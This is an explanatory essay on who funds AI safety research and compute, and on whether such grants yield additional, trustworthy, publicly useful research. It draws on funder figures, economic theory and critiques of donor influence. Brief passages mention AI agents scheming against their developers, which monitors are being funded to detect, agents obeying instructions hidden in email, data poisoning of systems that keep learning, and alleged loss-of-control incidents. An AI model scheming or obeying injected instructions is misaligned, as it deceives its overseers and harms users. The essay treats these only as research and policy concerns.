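# Whether grants and subsidies for AI safety research and compute serve public goals

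## Who pays for AI safety research, and what would count as a public benefit

AI safety research is the study of how to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or unintended behaviour. The UK government defines alignment, one large branch of the field, as the effort to make advanced systems act reliably as people intend (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, 2026). Other researchers test models for dangerous abilities, study their inner workings to explain their behaviour, or design safeguards meant to work even when a model misbehaves. The companies that build the models do some of this research. Universities, nonprofit laboratories and government institutes do the rest, and most of them have no product to sell and depend on outside funding.

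Governments, foundations and AI companies fund AI safety research and provide computing time for it. People disagree about what the public gets in return. Some think markets undersupply safety research, so outside support has to fill the gap. Critics say this support mainly benefits the people who give or receive it. Others argue that subsidised safety work can help companies build dangerous systems sooner, and that the companies should pay for it themselves.

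Salaries are a large part of the cost, since the same researchers could work for an AI company. Computing time is another, because studying how a large model behaves requires running it many times, and sometimes retraining it, on expensive chips. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026), the head of AI grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, reported encouraging recipients to plan for bigger compute budgets and higher pay. The nonprofit laboratory FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had won commitments of more than $30 million during 2025. It planned to use the money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, start a technical governance team, take on at least 20 fellows annually and hold three workshops a year instead of two.

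Funders also need people to find and vet projects. In spring 2026, a Coefficient grantmaker argued in *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. One reader, who has judged proposals for a different fund, doubted this and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. The grantmaker replied that some good groups want to rely less on Coefficient, that some could spend more but not well enough to meet its standard, and that others were waiting for a review that no one had time to do. A funding gap at a good organisation is therefore weak evidence that the field is short of money.

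### Forms of support

A project grant pays for a defined piece of research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, makes such grants through its AI Safety Fund. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, which shared more than $5 million. One of them, Apollo Research, was to build monitors that detect when AI agents are scheming, or pursuing hidden aims against their developers' wishes.

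General support lets the recipient decide how to spend the money. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest from the grant platform Manifund, reports that Coefficient gave the training organisation BlueDot Impact $25.6 million in general support over three years. A fellowship or career grant pays a person instead of an organisation. BlueDot now makes its own grants, offering up to $200,000 to people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity.

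Support in computing time comes in two main kinds. A company can give credits, which are free or discounted time that researchers often have to use with one supplier. Nvidia recently made a very large donation of compute for safety research in Britain. A government or university can also buy a public computer and share out time on it among applicants. Some programmes combine several kinds of support, such as the UK's Alignment Project, which offers grants, compute and mentoring.

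Prizes pay for results, so whoever wants to win one normally has to finance the work first. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main donor has been the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting independently supervised inspections between rival AI laboratories. SFF will also consider grants towards such inspections. Some prizes reward work that already exists. The small Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that accept correction, had paid out $75,000 in such prizes by the end of September 2026. A retroactive prize cannot have caused the work that won it unless the researcher was counting on one, so it can encourage new research only by leading researchers to hope for later prizes.

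Unlike all of these, an equity investment gives the funder a share in the company, and so a financial interest in its success. Halcyon Futures, which helps to start new safety organisations, makes grants and also invests up to $5 million, sometimes much more. According to Manifund, Coefficient announced in October 2026 that by default it would keep no stake in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies it backs. The shares go to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that Coefficient has no financial interest in companies that its policy grants might affect.

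### The main funders

The amounts below come from Manifund's bulletin as it stood on 1 November 2026. Manifund also makes grants, so it appears in its own table. Manifund describes many of the numbers as best guesses from public information.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Status of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Expected commitments |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Manifund's estimate; no list of recipients yet |
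| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Target from a hiring page that Longview has since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Ceiling for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | Money it hoped to mobilise by year end |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Recommended in its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Expected total of a first round; results unpublished |
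| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | Private communication to Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | almost $0 | $11m | Projection from about $9.1m given by 1 November |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10m | Yearly share of a €50m pledge over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Projection from $7.05m given by 1 November |
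| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | Mostly money left over from its predecessor |

The rows add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals don't measure the amount of research done, and the 2026 total is much less certain than the 2025 one.

Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of both columns, so its figures need the most care. Manifund's 2025 figure combines Coefficient's funds for the transition to powerful AI ($324.3 million) and for global catastrophic risks more broadly ($85 million). Coefficient reports a narrower $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training, events and the like), up from $168 million in 2024. For 2026, the sources conflict about what the $1 billion covers. Manifund's profile of Coefficient describes it as an allocation to catastrophic risks as a whole. Coefficient's own September post, the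 more direct source, gives "over $1 billion" for the AI portfolio alone and lists biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far that year. It is more cautious to assume that the sum covers all catastrophic risks, but even if it covers only AI, it pays for a lot besides research.

The total also counts commitments, which far exceed the cash paid out. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than the roughly $287 million that Manifund could find in both funds' public lists for the year to date. The recent awards include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. If a three-year award is counted in the year it is decided, as the word "committed" suggests, much of the 2026 money will fund work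 in 2027 and later.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, shows how far pledges can exceed payments. In October 2025 it promised $25 billion for health and AI resilience but, as WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) points out, gave no time frame. In March 2026 it promised at least $1 billion over the next year. By late September, according to Inside Philanthropy reporting relayed by Manifund, it had approved grant agreements worth more than $750 million, which it was counting towards the $1 billion goal, and had paid out nearly $200 million. These sums cover all its programmes, including medical research.

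The record on safety is even thinner. OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* said in June 2026 that the foundation was "working to finalize" more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, but the foundation had not published a list of them by 1 November. Resilience also includes biological threats, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so safety research in the ordinary sense will get only part of the money. The foundation's plans indicate that this part should go to independent testing, industry standards and basic research on preventing or detecting safety problems. The foundation did make grants in 2025, despite the zero for that year. According to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, it awarded $40.5 million to 208 community organisations, but for a different purpose.

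Several smaller rows have similar weaknesses. Longview mostly advises wealthy donors and moves their money, and in its latest public statement it said only that 2026 should be "substantially bigger" than 2025. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit that also covers causes such as animal welfare. Astralis had mobilised more than $60 million by August, but "mobilised" may mean raised and not yet granted. SFF's figure consists of recommendations, one of which the fund withdrew in October after announcing the round.

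The table counts some money twice. Coefficient funds BlueDot, which then makes grants. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gives part of its money through Manifund. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, sent about $2 million of its remaining money to Lightcone Commons and some of the rest to its successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Manifund judges that these overlaps do not change the overall picture, and the transfers it documents are small compared with the totals. Adding recipients' announcements to funders' totals would also count money twice. For example, FAR.AI's $30 million came in part from Coefficient, SFF and Schmidt Sciences.

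The list of names also makes the field look more diverse than it is, because a researcher turned down by one fund can apply to another and still be asking for the same person's money. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, although Coefficient also directed more than $200 million from other donors in 2025, across all causes, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of SFF's 2026 main round, while Tallinn gave $34 million, and both men fund Lightcone Commons.

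Manifund's main table does not include government programmes (such as the American scheme AI Forge), donations of compute, or the developers' own spending on safety.

### Beside the developers' budgets

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, spend much more. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) first reported OpenAI's audited accounts. *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (Jacobs) draws on the same documents and gives research and development costs of $7.81 billion in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025. OpenAI's rival Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, about three times as much as the year before, according to *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (The Korea Times, 2026). The $566 million in the table is about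 2% of OpenAI's research and development costs and Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending combined for 2025.

Both sides of the comparison grew in 2026. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of the year was $8.95 billion, or roughly $49 million a day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and the company's internal use of its own models. Coefficient's grant to Resolution, the largest it has made for AI safety, would have covered a little over three days of the full bill. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $9.3 billion in the first quarter, about five times the total of the 2026 column.

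These figures are not directly comparable, because the developers' totals include whatever they spend on their own safety teams, and Anthropic's compute also serves paying customers. A ratio of 2% also does not prove that safety research gets too little, since writing a careful test for a model may cost far less than training the model. The comparison does show that outside researchers cannot repeat the largest experiments on grants of this size. It also shows that a developer could pay for most outside projects with a small share of its own budget, so it is reasonable to ask whether the developer would have paid if no one else had.

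### Terms for judging a grant

Economists call something a *public good* if many people can use it at once and nobody can easily keep out people who have not paid. A published method for detecting deception in a model is an example, because any developer can adopt it without leaving less for others.

A hypothetical $1 million grant from a foundation to a laboratory for a safety project illustrates the remaining terms. *Crowding out* occurs when a grant displaces money that others would have spent on the same work. Here, a second donor hears of the grant and cancels the $300,000 it had planned to give. *Fungibility* is the recipient's ability to move its own money elsewhere once a grant covers a cost. The laboratory had set aside $200,000 for the project and now spends it on a new product.

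*Additionality* is the research that would not have existed without the support. The project would have had $500,000 anyway, so the $1 million grant added at most $500,000 worth of research. *Rent* is payment above what was needed to get the work done. If the laboratory would have done the same work for $100,000 less, that $100,000 is rent, and the additional research falls to at most $400,000. This calculation understates the benefit to the field if the second donor gives the $300,000 it still has to another safety team.

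Such sums leave out *donor steering*, which is a funder's influence, deliberate or not, on what researchers study, who does the research, or what they publish. In the invented case, the laboratory's next proposal omits a study that might embarrass the foundation, although nobody asked the laboratory to drop it.

### The test

Support for safety research serves the public if it leads to research that would not otherwise exist, if other people can trust and use the findings, and if the research reduces harm more than the same money could have elsewhere.

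The first condition is additionality, which depends on what would have happened without the grant. Nobody can observe that directly, so the best evidence comes from comparing similar applicants who did and did not receive money. A funder's report of how much it gave, or a recipient's list of papers, is not enough to establish additionality.

The second condition has two separate requirements, that outsiders can trust a result and that other developers can use it. If a company fixes a flaw in its own model without telling anyone, its customers are safer, but outsiders cannot check the fix and other developers learn nothing from it. Publishing in full can be dangerous, as with a study of how a model could help someone make a biological weapon. In such a case, it may be enough for the researchers to share the details with a government institute and with the other developers who face the same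 problem.

The third condition concerns the next best use of the money. Coefficient Giving also funds global health and farm animal welfare, so the money it spends on AI safety is not available for those causes. It says it expects to keep refusing even good proposals in order to save money and staff for its most important bets. This condition is the hardest to apply because a disaster that did not happen leaves no record, so estimates of the harm avoided rest largely on judgement. Those estimates also have to subtract any harm that results if a safety project makes AI systems more powerful as a by-product.

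A grant can pass the test even if its funder is self-interested. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth around $130 billion according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), so it gains when the company does well. If it funded an independent evaluation that exposed faults in every company's models, including OpenAI's, and no one else was willing to fund it, the grant would have a strong claim to pass. A grant from a donor with nothing to gain can fail, for example if another foundation was about to support the same project.

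A funder's self-interest is a reason to check more carefully, above all whether it would have paid for the work anyway and whether it influenced the results. Some funders try to prevent this doubt. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and Coefficient gives away its shares. These precautions make the findings easier to trust, but they don't help establish whether the research would have happened anyway.

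## The case that safety research is an underfunded public good

The claim that outside money for AI safety fills a gap in the market rests on an older argument about science. The economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow made that argument around 1960, when both worked with the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They were studying whether private companies would do as much research as society should want.

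Nelson's *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) describes a company that chooses research projects by comparing their cost with what it expects to earn, ignoring benefits to anyone else. If the company can collect most of the benefit, as it often can when it improves one of its own products, it will do roughly the right amount of research. It can't count on doing so with basic research, because nobody knows in advance where the results will be useful. Nelson's example is Louis Pasteur, who was studying chicken cholera when he accidentally gave a batch of birds a weak strain. They fell ill and recovered. When he later gave them a fresh culture that should have killed them, they stayed healthy, and he investigated why. A poultry company that had paid for the experiment would have earned very little of what vaccination has since been worth.

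Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave three reasons to expect too little research from competing companies. First, research often fails, and a company can't easily insure itself against failure, since a payout would weaken its reason to succeed. Second, it is hard to charge everyone who benefits from the result. Arrow imagined tests showing that a certain metal resists high heat. The tests benefit everyone who then uses the metal for that purpose, as well as the next researcher who thinks of trying related metals, but no patent system could charge them all. Third, knowledge costs almost nothing to pass on, so any price high enough to pay for the research will keep out some people who could have used the result at no extra cost.

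Selling the knowledge privately doesn't solve the problem, because buyers can't judge what a discovery is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) makes the same argument about computing research and adds that a potential buyer gains something even if the deal falls through, because general information about a discovery can be commercially useful.

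Arrow also showed that an inventor who could prevent all copying would still not collect the full value of a major invention. If a new method cuts the cost of making a product from *c* to *c′*, the inventor can charge manufacturers a royalty of at most *c* − *c′* per unit, because they would go back to the old method if the royalty were any higher. If the saving is modest, the inventor charges all of it and the product's price stays the same. If the saving is very large, the inventor earns more with a lower royalty, which brings the price below *c* and increases sales, so customers keep part of the gain. Arrow tentatively concluded from this that markets are biased against major inventions.

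His remedy was to have the government, or some other body that doesn't have to make a profit, pay for research. He thought the bias was worst in basic research, whose results mostly feed into other research.

### From inventions to accidents

Much of this carries over to AI safety. A developer that publishes a safety method has paid for all the failed attempts behind it, while its rivals get the method for nothing. It could keep an advantage over them by keeping the method secret. Companies have some reason to share, because an accident at one could bring distrust and regulation on all. Nelson mentioned joint industry laboratories as one solution, and the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund is roughly a version of this. But each member still does best if the others pay, and the fund's announced round of grants was small.

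Safety research also differs from the research Nelson and Arrow had in mind because its main benefit is avoided harm, much of which would fall on people who never dealt with the developer. After an accident, a company can lose customers and reputation and have to pay damages, but it can't lose more than it owns, while the damage to everyone else has no such limit. In May 2026, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* described growing alarm among American officials at the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos. Criminals could use such a model to attack a hospital that isn't a customer of the company that built it. A safeguard that would prevent $10 million of damage might therefore be worth only $2 million to the developer. Grants are one response, but some critics of subsidies would rather make developers pay for the danger they create.

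A safety test is useful to outsiders only if they believe the result. When a developer chooses and pays its own tester, a clean report is weaker evidence, because the tester may worry about losing the next contract. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does some independent testing, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Reuters reported that developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards so that CAISI can look for national security risks. The public pays for CAISI's testers, but developers could also fund independent testing, for example through a levy, if they had no say over who did it. The need for independence is therefore a good argument for keeping developers from choosing their testers, but a weaker one for using public money.

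### An example with numbers

Suppose a safety project would cost a company $1 million. It would bring the company $0.6 million, perhaps because customers would complain less, and it would be worth $3 million to other people. The total benefit is more than three times the cost, but the company would lose $0.4 million, so it declines. A grant of $0.4 million would cover the loss and make the project possible, producing $3 million of benefit for other people.

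If the project would bring the company $1.2 million, the company would go ahead without help and make a profit of $0.2 million. With the same grant, it would do the same research and make $0.6 million. Other people would get their $3 million in both cases, so the whole grant is rent and pays for no additional research.

A funder can rarely tell which of these companies it is dealing with, because the company knows best what the project is worth to it and has a reason to understate that value. But the funder doesn't need to be certain. If half of the companies that receive such grants would have gone ahead anyway, each $0.4 million still buys an average of $1.5 million in benefits.

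Whether that is good value depends on what else the money could do. A university with nothing to sell might need the full $1.0 million for a similar project that is also worth $3 million to others, or $3 per dollar granted. A grant to the company yields $7.50 per dollar if it changes the company's decision and nothing if it doesn't. The two options are equal when 60% of grants to companies don't change their decisions, and the university is the better choice above that share. This is one reason to fund universities and nonprofits even though the funder must pay the full cost, although another donor might have funded their work anyway.

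The $3 million is the hardest figure to estimate in practice. Arrow thought funders could at best estimate future returns from past ones, and AI safety is a young field with few past returns to measure.

### AI Forge

The US government gives a similar reason for AI Forge, a programme that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, developed with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and in collaboration with CAISI. DARPA's *AI Forge*, a guide for university teams, says the armed forces and intelligence agencies need AI systems that can work where lives are at stake, act faster than people can supervise them and connect securely to old equipment. According to the guide, companies give priority to other work because the research problems involved have no "immediate commercial payoff", so the problems remain "underfunded and under-explored".

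AI Forge is meant to support research on interpretability (explaining why a model behaves as it does), control (keeping a system to what its operators intend) and adversarial robustness (resisting deliberate attack). The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a programme on these three subjects. DARPA worked out some of the details at a workshop in January 2026 with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. The agency plans to update the list of problems every six months.

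Each project in DARPA's AI Forge program will last up to a year and receive $750,000 to $3 million, or sometimes more, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA posts AI Forge Program RFI*. DARPA expects to make several awards a year and wants to give the researchers access to the most advanced models and to computing on the scale that frontier companies use. Arrow suggested something similar in 1962. He believed that individual talent mattered more than the firm, and that if researchers could rent the equipment they needed, funders could support many people who didn't work for a large company.

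A forum of companies, universities and government bodies will oversee the projects. According to GovSignals, which hosts a guide to the application process, a nonprofit called Riverside Research collects the proposals, and a Governing Council invites selected teams to a "Pitch Day" before making the final choice. Participants are supposed to share their results, preferably under open-source licences, and DARPA told universities that couldn't accept this not to respond to its call for information. The call drew nearly 130 responses. NSF had planned to launch the forum in summer 2026, but in late August GovSignals listed no active projects or published results, so the programme can be judged only on its plans so far.

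Research isn't a public good just because it has no commercial payoff. If only the armed forces need a tool, they can buy it, as they buy other equipment that civilians have no use for. AI Forge fits Arrow's argument better where its results would help people outside defence. One problem on DARPA's list is how to find out, without seeing inside the model, why an AI agent failed after a long series of steps. A good answer would help anyone outside the developer who has to investigate an accident. Another problem is how to secure systems that keep learning from live data after their release, since an enemy could corrupt them by tampering with the data. DARPA holds that the operational benefits of such systems outweigh the risks, but someone whose main concern is public safety might prefer not to use them at all.

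The rules on sharing also make it unclear who will benefit. If a team shares its findings only with the forum, a small company outside the forum gets nothing. DARPA tells the companies inside that taking part can give them more credibility in national security, a role in shaping how future systems are verified, and help from the country's best university researchers. If those benefits are real, it would be reasonable for the companies to pay part of the cost, just as the company in the first example still pays $0.6 million after receiving its grant.

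### The Resolution grant

Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to the alignment organisation Resolution is more than five times what ten AI Forge awards of $3 million each would cost. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reported in July that the nonprofit had existed only since June, and that the grant was around four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it began as a nonprofit.

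According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is a base amount, which includes a small budget for grants to other researchers. The remaining $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute Resolution needs. Resolution plans to combine mathematical theory with experiments, and to have AI systems do part of the reasoning. It hopes either to give stronger grounds for confidence that advanced AI will behave as intended, or to find out what makes this so hard.

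This kind of research fits the public-good argument well. Theory mostly helps other researchers, as Arrow said of basic research in general, and any developer could use a sound result. Evidence that a popular approach to alignment will fail could be very valuable to the public, but a company that relies on that approach might prefer not to look for it.

Resolution gives a different reason for the size of the grant. It argues that developers are building dangerous systems very quickly and have far more money than the nonprofits, and it wants to put rigorous alignment research on a "(closer to) even footing" with the developers. This difference in wealth makes hiring harder, but it doesn't show that there is too little alignment theory. Resolution intends to pay well above the usual level at nonprofits and universities, but it won't match the shares that frontier companies offer. It also rules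 out large training runs, so it can come much closer to matching the companies in theoretical research than in experiments on the largest models.

The conditional $52 million protects Coefficient from paying for staff and computers that Resolution turns out not to need, but it doesn't reward good results. Arrow saw the same weakness in military research contracts, which covered a contractor's costs and added a fixed fee. He compared such arrangements to fire insurance, which makes owners less careful about preventing fires. But he thought that paying only for results would expose researchers to more risk than they could bear, and that the hope of another contract would keep them from becoming too careless. Resolution has a similar incentive, because it wants to raise larger sums from several funders once it can show some success.

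For now, Coefficient is the only funder, and it confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. Speed matters if Resolution is right that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could arrive within a few years. But a fast decision also leaves less time to find out whether someone else would have paid. Much of the public benefit depends on how Resolution shares its findings, which it doesn't explain in its announcement.

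### Why developers might do this work anyway

The strongest reason to doubt the case for outside funding is that AI companies have a commercial incentive to make their products safe. Businesses won't trust an AI agent with their accounts if it deletes files or follows instructions that a stranger has hidden in an email. AI companies already employ safety researchers.

Nelson's own reasoning strengthens this objection. He expected companies with a wide range of products to do more basic research, because they were more likely to have a use for whatever they found. The chemical company Du Pont let Wallace Carothers study, with no practical aim, a new class of large molecules because it believed almost any breakthrough in the field would be valuable to it. The work led to nylon. A general-purpose AI model has customers in nearly every industry. If its developer learns something basic about how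 such models work, it can use the discovery across its whole business, so it should be unusually willing to fund such research.

Economists have tested the idea on other industries. *Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019) fitted an economic model to data on French companies from 2000 to 2006. It confirmed that companies active in more industries spend a larger share of their research budgets on basic research. Even so, companies did not take account of 68% of the benefits that basic research spread across industries. Total research spending was not far below the ideal level, but companies did too little basic research and too much applied research. The best policy in the model subsidised 49% of the cost of basic research and 11% of the cost of applied research. A single rate for both did little good because it encouraged even more applied research.

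These percentages depend heavily on how the model is built. When the economists removed the distinction between basic and applied research, the model's best policy was to discourage research. The model also leaves out harm to bystanders, which is central to AI safety. Applying the 49% to AI would be a mistake, but the study shows how companies can spend heavily on research and still neglect one kind of it.

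The objection is therefore right about part of safety research. Business customers also want some of the problems on DARPA's list solved, such as how to stop an agent that has begun to stray from its instructions. A developer has less reason to pay for a common benchmark that makes its model look worse than a rival's, or for methods that let outsiders investigate its failures without its help. It has the least reason to pay for research that might show its next model is too dangerous to release.

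The division between basic and applied research is only a rough guide to which work companies will neglect. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, admitted that in 1959 he still partly believed that basic researchers took little interest in practical uses. Studying the history of the transistor taught him that much basic research begins with a practical puzzle. In interpretability, for example, the same discovery can improve scientists' understanding of a model and help its developer fix it. Nelson had also come to think that "market failure" was too narrow an explanation for public support of universities. Universities have their own traditions and are more used than companies to making their findings fully public. This is a reason to fund safety research at a university even when a company is willing to do similar work in private.

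A funder that pays more for neglected work also gives companies a reason to describe their ordinary work as neglected. Akcigit and colleagues found that a higher subsidy for basic research remained worthwhile as long as companies mislabelled less than about half of their research. If safety research is similar, funders can tolerate a fair amount of mislabelling, but they would need to check how companies use the money.

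## The case that funding serves those who give and receive it

Critics think funders of safety research also pay for things they want for themselves, and that researchers who need the money adapt to this, often without noticing. They therefore question the assumption behind the economic case for supporting this research, which is that funders want the public benefit and only have trouble finding the right projects.

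*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares large technology companies with tobacco companies and finds that they used similar strategies in dealing with universities. According to the paper, funding academic research makes a company look socially responsible and gives it influence over events and decisions at the universities it funds. The funding can also affect which questions individual scientists ask and help the company find receptive academics whom it can use later, and a company can get all of these benefits without asking anyone to falsify a result.

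The comparison fits AI safety imperfectly, because tobacco companies wanted scientists to cast doubt on a danger, while many funders of AI safety pay people to warn of one. But a funder can also gain from deciding which dangers get attention. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues describe how a community formed around existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. The community's ideas spread through career advice, web forums, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. Other communities work on harms that AI systems already cause.

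*Contesting AI Safety*, in Tech Policy Press, uses this study to argue that the same culture drives much of today's research and policymaking. If that is right, a donor who pays for career advice and prizes may affect which risks politicians take seriously. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the milder criticism that researchers worried about existential risk escaped the burdens of academia by building their own intellectual world, but may have lost some of its strengths too.

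Critics often call the result *capture*, meaning that a field comes to serve the interests of those it should scrutinise. Meredith Whittaker, then at New York University, used the word in the title of her essay *The steep cost of capture* (2021). *Capital and CHI* (2025) cites her among researchers who study capital's influence on research, and argues that technology has tied the study of human-computer interaction closely to capital. The paper is mainly theoretical, so it doesn't show how common capture is in AI safety. A better way to judge the argument is to look at how a funder's influence would reach a researcher.

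### How influence works

A funder influences a field by deciding what to pay for. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and several other funders offered up to $10 million for research on what happens when many AI systems interact. The subject is worth studying, but the offer gave researchers with different ideas a reason to rewrite them to fit. Coefficient Giving takes some applications but finds most of its grants through its own research, according to Manifund. The OpenAI Foundation does not take applications for AI safety work, so researchers have to guess what would interest it.

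A grant's conditions can also favour the funder. Mercor, which supplies human experts to AI developers, has committed $5 million to safety research and may provide some of it as time with experts from its own platform. It accepts small startups only if they don't sell AI training data, a condition that probably excludes some of its competitors.

Funders also choose which people to support, and a fairly small group makes many of those choices. JueYan Zhang runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and advises Schmidt Sciences on its safety programme. The head of that programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asked a panel of outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants, and one panel member, FAR.AI, has received SFF money. The panel only advises, and some overlap is hard to avoid because few people understand the field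 well enough to judge it. Still, a researcher who has made a bad impression on a few people may have trouble with several funds at once.

Some work requires a developer's permission. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced a scheme that lets the outside organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire study its models from inside the company. They can receive unfinished models, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But OpenAI limits what they can see and publish. UA.News' *OpenAI залучить шістьох дослідників Apollo для оцінювання безпеки ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch's reporting, says OpenAI picks the employees Apollo may consult and can restrict the evidence Apollo publishes for its conclusions. OpenAI may withhold information to protect security or intellectual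 property, but it agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. In the same story, which HeadTopics reposted as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Apollo has publicly described the limits on its own access, so the arrangement hasn't silenced it. The arrangement will face a harder test if an assessor reaches a damaging conclusion and needs the restricted evidence to convince anyone.

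Recipients also have to think about the next grant. BlueDot Impact grew from 6 to 20 people in six months and plans to reach about 50 within another year. If a funder covering 60% of a 50-person organisation's budget withdrew, around 30 people could lose their jobs. The director therefore has a good reason to avoid quarrelling with the funder, even if the funder would never punish disagreement. Funding can also fall through without a quarrel. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund reports that the money seems not to have materialised.

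Grant funding can lead to self-censorship. In October 2026, SFF withdrew its support for an alignment researcher because of public statements that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The company that runs SFF's grant rounds also says it doesn't want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public debate about AI. SFF may have had good reasons, but other applicants have now seen that they could lose a grant over a public statement. A harsh critic of AI companies might reasonably wonder which statements SFF would object to. It is hard to know how many people keep quiet as a result, because nobody records the studies that researchers decided not to propose. Studies of sponsorship in other fields can measure only some of this effect.

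Finally, the funder improves its reputation, sometimes cheaply. In February 2026, OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the UK's Alignment Project, about what the company spent on research and development every three and a half hours in 2025. The gift brought OpenAI favourable news coverage and a place in what the British government calls an international coalition. It may also have paid for valuable research, but readers of the announcement couldn't judge that because the research hadn't been done yet.

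### What funders and recipients may want

A good reputation can make it easier for a developer to hire and perhaps bring it milder rules. A grant programme shows the developer which outside researchers are good, and some of them may later want a job there. The developer may also get useful research. ITPro reports that Goodfire's work inside OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish its findings.

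The same scheme helps OpenAI meet its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control over its systems. If politicians decide that voluntary checks are enough, they have less reason to impose stricter ones. This doesn't prove that OpenAI invited the assessors to avoid stricter checks, and the assessors could still find real faults. Chip and cloud companies have another reason to give away computing time, because recipients may become customers.

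Governments may want prestige, new industry or military strength. Britain has attracted a promise from Nvidia of computing time valued at $250 million over five years for research on the safety and security of AI agents. A British minister could present this as both a safety programme and a success for the technology sector. The American programme AI Forge openly serves the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Its second round offers awards of about $1.5 million, and only US universities can apply. This rule excludes foreign teams even if their proposals are better, which makes more sense for gaining national advantage than for finding the best safety research.

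A philanthropist may want to spread a worldview. Jaan Tallinn's published priorities for SFF include liability laws, speed limits on AI, and off-switches. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, pays people who make online content about AI safety and prioritizes material on what it calls the industry's "race-to-replace". These donors are open about their political aims. Even people who share their fears can object that a few unelected rich people have an unusually large say in the debate.

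Opponents of AI regulation go further and accuse safety donors of promoting rules that only the largest developers can afford. Suppose a law requires audits that cost $20 million a year. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on audits, while a startup with $100 million would spend 20%. The large developer might welcome the law because it keeps the startup out of the market. If donors paid for the research behind the law, they would have helped that developer, whether or not they meant to.

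This depends on how legislators write the law. If they exempt small companies, or cover only models that are very expensive to train, the startup pays nothing. Some of what donors want, including Tallinn's speed limits, would also be bad for the largest developers. Compliance costs are a good reason to examine each proposed rule, but they are weak evidence of donors' motives.

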